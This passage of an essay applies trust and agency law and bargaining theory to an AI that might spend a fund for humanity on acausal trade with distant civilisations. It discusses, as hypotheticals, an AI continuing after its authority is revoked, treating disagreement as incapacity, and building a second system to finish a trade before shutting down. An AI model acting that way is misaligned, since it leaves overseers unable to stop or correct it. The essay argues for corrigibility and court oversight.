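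A defendant can be liable for dishonest assistance without having received anything. But predicting a breach does not amount to assisting it, and a judgment against a civilisation that never learns of it would be useless.

The fund can sue the local suppliers, but those that gave full value in good faith, like the utility, have a complete defence. Only a supplier that knew the company was misusing the fund might have to repay it. The fund can also keep whatever remains of the project. If machines worth 2 units remain when people discover the trade, they belong to the fund, and its loss falls to 8.

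The AI has no assets of its own, so any compensation would have to come from the company. The company is liable if it breached its duties, and under section 1008 of the Code a clause in the trust's terms cannot excuse bad faith or reckless indifference to the beneficiaries. But a company can manage far more than it owns. If it holds 100 units for humanity and has 1 unit of its own, it cannot replace a loss of 10 units.

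### Stopping the transfer beforehand

The law on transfers from an ordinary trust can be lenient because remedies are available afterwards. The Wang descendants recovered their trust's assets more than 17 years after the trustee gave them away, since another trustee still held them. A fund that spends resources on an acausal trade has almost no chance of recovering them, so its safeguards have to work before the resources are spent.

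Section 1001 of the Code already lets a court forbid a breach of trust that "may occur", suspend a trustee or put a special fiduciary in charge. These powers cannot stop a trade that people learn of only when it is over. A possible remedy is in section 108, under which a trustee who wants to move a trust's administration to another state must give the main beneficiaries at least sixty days' notice, and loses the authority to move it if one of them objects in time. It would make sense to require similar notice before the company spends anything substantial on a project that will bring nothing into the fund. Among eight billion people somebody would always object, so the veto should belong to the attorney general or a court.

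The AI should also be unable to complete such a transfer by itself. An independent custodian could hold the 100 units and release them only for a stated project, checking the project's total cost rather than each invoice. It could pay in stages and require that the fund own any equipment, so that people who stopped the project halfway would have something to recover. These precautions would slow good projects as well as bad ones, which is a reason to limit them to spending the fund could not get back.

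Money set aside for compensation would help with smaller losses. A court can require a trustee to provide a bond, a guarantee that someone else will pay if the trustee defaults. The company could be required to provide one before giving an AI control of any resources, and the cost might make it more careful. But a bond can't protect humanity as a whole against losing a tenth of what it has. The guarantor's money would come from other people on Earth, so paying the claim would only change who bears the loss.

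## Revocable authority and commitments that must hold

Staged payments and an independent custodian would let people stop a project for distant civilisations partway through. But a civilisation that trades by prediction has little reason to do its part if it foresees that people will stop the project. The power to stop protects the people the AI serves but makes the AI a less attractive trading partner.

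### Taking authority back

Rachael can end Sam's authority to buy for the station at any time, even if she promised him in writing that it would last five years. Under section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent's actual authority ends once the agent has notice that the principal has revoked it, regardless of any agreement between them. Sam may have a claim against Rachael for breaking her promise, but he no longer has authority to order tyres for the station.

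The UK Supreme Court applied the same rule to a wine business in *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited* (2016). D&D, an English company, sold wine in Britain for the Australian winemaker Angove's and collected the price from customers. D&D became insolvent in April 2012, when two retailers still owed A$874,928.81. Two days later Angove's withdrew D&D's authority to collect the money. D&D's liquidators wanted to collect it anyway, deduct the commission, and leave Angove's to claim the rest alongside D&D's other creditors. The court held that the withdrawal took effect immediately. Lord Sumption said that agency depends on loyalty, and that courts will not force anyone to continue such a relationship.

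The main exception is a power given as security. Suppose Rachael borrows money from a bank and gives the bank a power to sell her tow truck if she does not repay. She cannot cancel that power by changing her mind, and it would normally survive her death. Under section 3.13, the power ends when she repays the loan or the bank gives it up. The exception is narrow. As Sumption explained, the parties must agree that the power is irrevocable and must intend it to secure an interest of the agent's own, such as a debt, and not just the agent's wish to go on earning commission.

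An AI could try to use this exception on a distant civilisation's behalf, because section 3.12 lets someone hold such a power for a third person's benefit. But the power must protect a title or secure a duty, and humanity owes the civilisation no legal duty. The AI would also hold the power against humanity, as the bank holds its power against Rachael. Since nobody can ask the civilisation to give the power up, people could free themselves only by completing the trade.

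### Where the conflict lies

Revocable authority causes little trouble in ordinary commerce. If Sam orders tyres on Monday with Rachael's permission and she dismisses him on Tuesday, he can't place future orders for her, but she still has to pay for the tyres. A court will enforce the existing order, so the supplier doesn't have to rely on Sam's determination to see it through.

A deal with a distant civilisation has no court behind it, so revoking the AI's authority and breaking the deal come to the same thing. The conflict runs as follows:

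1. The civilisation will help humans only if it predicts that the AI will perform its side of the trade.
2. Performing takes time, so people may discover the project before the AI has finished it.
3. Many of them will object, because they can see the cost but not the return.
4. An AI with revocable authority stops when its principals tell it to.
5. No court will make the principals resume the project or pay for stopping it.
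6. The civilisation can foresee all this, and will therefore offer little or nothing.

The second and third premises are weaker than they look, although the argument seems to call for an AI that carries on even if its authority is revoked. The civilisation's expected gain depends on whether people will stop the project, not on whether they are allowed to. Shops that accept returns, for example, never get most of their goods back. Suppose the finished project is worth 30 to the civilisation, an unfinished one is worth nothing, and the civilisation gives up 12 for its side of the trade. It can expect to gain as long as the chance that people let the AI finish is above 40 per cent. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the project is worth 6 to it on average, and it would have to offer humans much less. So the AI's offer loses value as revocation becomes more likely, but the mere possibility of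 revocation does not make it worthless.

The second premise is false for anything the AI can do immediately. If people approve an hour of computing that a civilisation would value, and the AI runs it right away, the civilisation only has to predict their approval.

Cooperation through correlated decisions hardly raises the problem at all, because no partner's choice depends on a forecast that this particular AI will perform.

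### What "binding" can mean without a court

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä defines the ability to commit as the ability to give others an accurate model of what one will do. Early writers on AI safety often imagined AIs doing this by reading each other's source code. Leskelä thinks this fits poorly with current methods, which may produce systems as opaque to one another as human brains are. Several AIs could instead jointly build a much more powerful arbitrator to check whether each intends to keep its word. Civilisations that cannot contact each other cannot build an arbitrator together, so each would have to work out the other's intentions from afar.

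If a civilisation manages this, the AI's commitment is "binding" only in the sense that the AI is disposed to keep it and the civilisation can tell. That disposition puts no obligation on anyone else, just as a gambler's willingness to sell his house to pay a bet does not make his children liable for the debt.

### Whether people may change their minds

If people never gave the AI permission to trade, stopping it withdraws no consent, and they owe nothing for doing so. What they owe is less clear if they authorised the trade knowing the facts and then changed their minds. A court would probably treat the trade as an unfinished gift, which people are generally free not to complete.

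Angove's could stop D&D from collecting money, but it still owed commission on the wine D&D had already sold. People who knowingly invited a civilisation's help might similarly owe it something morally for help already given, for example by finishing the current stage of the project. However, they cannot know that it has helped, and if it foresaw their withdrawal, it probably helped little. Any obligation therefore seems weak, and weaker still for descendants who never approved the trade.

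The AI might refuse to stop because its principals had told it to ignore later objections. Ulysses gave his sailors such an order when he had them tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The law has some room for such cases, because section 3.08 lets a written document preserve an agent's authority after the principal loses mental capacity. But people who come to reject evidential decision theory, or who decide they would rather spend the resources on hospitals, have not lost their capacity. A court should decide whether a principal is still competent, because an AI that treated disagreement as incapacity could never be stopped.

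An AI that continues after a competent principal has told it to stop no longer has actual authority. It is also no longer an agent, because the principal has lost control of it. A trustee can refuse what beneficiaries ask, but a court can remove a trustee. An AI that nobody can remove lacks that safeguard and can keep trading without the authority to do so.

AI safety researchers use "corrigibility" to mean an AI's willingness to accept correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates five requirements that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible AI shuts down when asked, and it does not try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button or to make them press it. Another requirement extends corrigibility to any AIs it creates. Without this requirement, an AI could build a second system to finish the trade and then obediently shut down.

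### What an AI that cannot commit gives up

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because few people would lend to a company they could not sue, so Schelling calls it "the power to make a promise". He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Both would be better off if the promise could bind, but the prisoner has no way to make it convincing.

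An AI that always stops when told may, like the prisoner, be unable to make a promise that others believe. If a trade would have given humans 15 units of value in return for 10, they miss a gain of 5 because nobody believed the AI would perform. The losses could be much larger between powerful rivals. Leskelä notes that, according to standard theories of international relations, nations struggle to avoid conflict indefinitely, even when they would all prefer peace, mainly because they cannot reliably commit to it.

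One of Schelling's remedies for mistrust is to divide a deal into small parts. If two people have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, they can contribute in small instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment at a time. This does not help distant civilisations, because neither can see whether the other has done its part.

Some people who study acausal trade think that individual deals matter less than norms that a great many civilisations would accept. Simulating a partner who is simulating you takes a lot of computing, while a general argument about what everyone could agree to takes much less and applies to many civilisations at once. One likely norm is respect for boundaries, which means crossing into what belongs to others only with their consent. On this view, each civilisation also has some influence over the norms and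 can refuse kinds of trade it dislikes.

This view could support giving the AI a standing permission to follow widely shared norms without asking each time. Such a permission would be less dangerous than a power to make deals, because norms about boundaries, like most of Bostrom's examples, require restraint rather than gifts. Civilisations that care about consent would also have some reason to accept that an AI stops when its own people withdraw their consent. But nobody knows whether such norms exist. Civilisations might merge their goals instead, and many of the participants might be AIs that escaped their makers' control and care little about consent.

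### Bargaining with a limited mandate

Having less authority can also help a negotiator. Schelling imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. If the buyer can bargain freely, the seller may hold out for nearly that much. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, a seller who knows this must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller has already made a binding commitment to take no less than $19,000, the tactic fails and there is no sale.

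The limit has to be well below the most the principal would give up. In Liu's negotiation tests, a careful rule-based program averaged 70 per cent of the best gain a faithful agent could reach. When Liu added one sentence in which the program revealed its limit, its gain fell to zero. That limit was the worst deal the principal would accept, whereas Schelling's board set its limit $4,000 below what the house was worth. If people would give up at most 10 units for some return, they should not write a cap of 10 into the fund's charter, because a civilisation that can predict the AI will know the cap.

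Such a civilisation will also predict whether people would raise the cap. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, follows Schelling in deriving a party's ability to commit from what it would lose by backing down. A cap that only a court can lift is therefore a much stronger commitment than one that managers can lift in an afternoon.

A firm cap is compatible with revocable authority, because the cap only limits increases and revocation only reduces authority. The founders could let people reduce or cancel the AI's authority at once, but make any increase slow and difficult. Immediate revocation would protect people from the AI, and the difficulty of raising the cap would protect them from a demanding counterpart.

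Limited authority is particularly useful against threats. Schelling describes negotiators discussing tariffs on cheese and cars. If their instructions bar them from considering other goods, the other side gains nothing at that meeting by threatening to raise a different tariff. Some lorries carry signs saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and locks, which gives a robber less reason to threaten the driver. A charter that gave the AI no power to make concessions under threat would protect the fund in the same way.

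Being unable to make credible promises offers some of the same protection. Voters in a secret ballot cannot profitably sell their votes or be effectively coerced, because nobody can check how they voted. Leskelä warns that a greater ability to commit would make threats more workable as well as trade. An AI that cannot commit loses some good trades but is harder to exploit.

None of this deters a civilisation that ignores the limit or would carry out the threat whatever humans did. A principal who has removed every way of conceding will then suffer the harm, even if a small concession would have prevented it.

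### Designs between full authority and none

The most cautious arrangement lets the AI study acausal trade but not engage in it. The AI could work on decision theory and estimate how strongly different agents' choices correlate, and people would lose only the cost of the research. Some kinds of study may be risky, however. Schelling remarks that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. An AI that models a particular threatening civilisation in detail can, in effect, receive its threats. People could therefore permit the AI to study general theory but not to build such models.

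People who want to allow some trades can attach conditions to the permission. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, describes delegated permissions that apply only under stated conditions, only after a certain date, or only with approval from a minimum number of people. The system can also limit how many times one agent may pass a permission on to another.

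For example, the AI might propose a trade that would use 1 unit. If five of seven independent reviewers approved, the permission would take effect 90 days later, unless a court objected or people changed their minds first. A custodian would then release the unit and the AI would spend it at once. This works only for projects that the AI can finish quickly, but it removes most of the conflict over revocation. People can withdraw until the unit is spent, and the civilisation has to predict only what they will decide.

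For a longer project, people could place the unit beyond their own reach by instructing the custodian to pay for the work until it is complete. They would give up the power to revoke, but only over a small amount and by their own decision. The custodian would keep the commitment, so the AI would not have to resist anyone and could remain fully corrigible.

Any lasting commitment may look foolish once people think of something new. Macé, Clifton and Kollin examine this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness*, using a game of chicken in which Alice faces a driver who can predict her policy. If she would never swerve, a normal opponent foresees this and swerves, and she loses nothing. If she would swerve when the opponent drives on, the opponent drives on, and she loses 1. If they crash, she loses 10.

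Alice commits never to swerve. Then the opponent keeps coming, and for the first time she thinks of the possibility that some drivers are crazy and never swerve whatever they predict. If she had thought of this at the start and given it a probability of 20 per cent, she would have expected to lose 2 by never swerving and only 1 by being willing to swerve. She would have chosen to swerve. (The two policies are equally good at 10 per cent.)

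A closed-minded Alice keeps her original commitment and risks the crash, while an open-minded Alice follows the policy she now thinks she should have chosen at the start, and swerves. But a normal opponent who understands this can deliberately drive at her so that she thinks of crazy drivers and gives way. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can both always choose the policy that is best according to Alice's later understanding and be immune to this kind of exploitation. They prefer to choose the best policy and accept occasional exploitation.

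The custodian's instructions could include an open-minded clause. It would let people end a project if they discovered a consideration that would have changed the original decision, such as convincing evidence that AIs' choices correlate only with those of agents who share their values. Wanting the unit back would not be enough. A civilisation could still rely on people not to act on ordinary regret, but would have to allow for the chance of a real discovery.

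Under the clause, someone would have to judge whether an objection rests on a discovery or is an excuse. The AI is a poor choice, because it could dismiss every objection as regret and become impossible to stop. A court or a panel that the AI does not advise should decide whether the custodian keeps paying. The AI should stop work whenever its principals tell it to, even if it thinks the panel would have sided with the civilisation.
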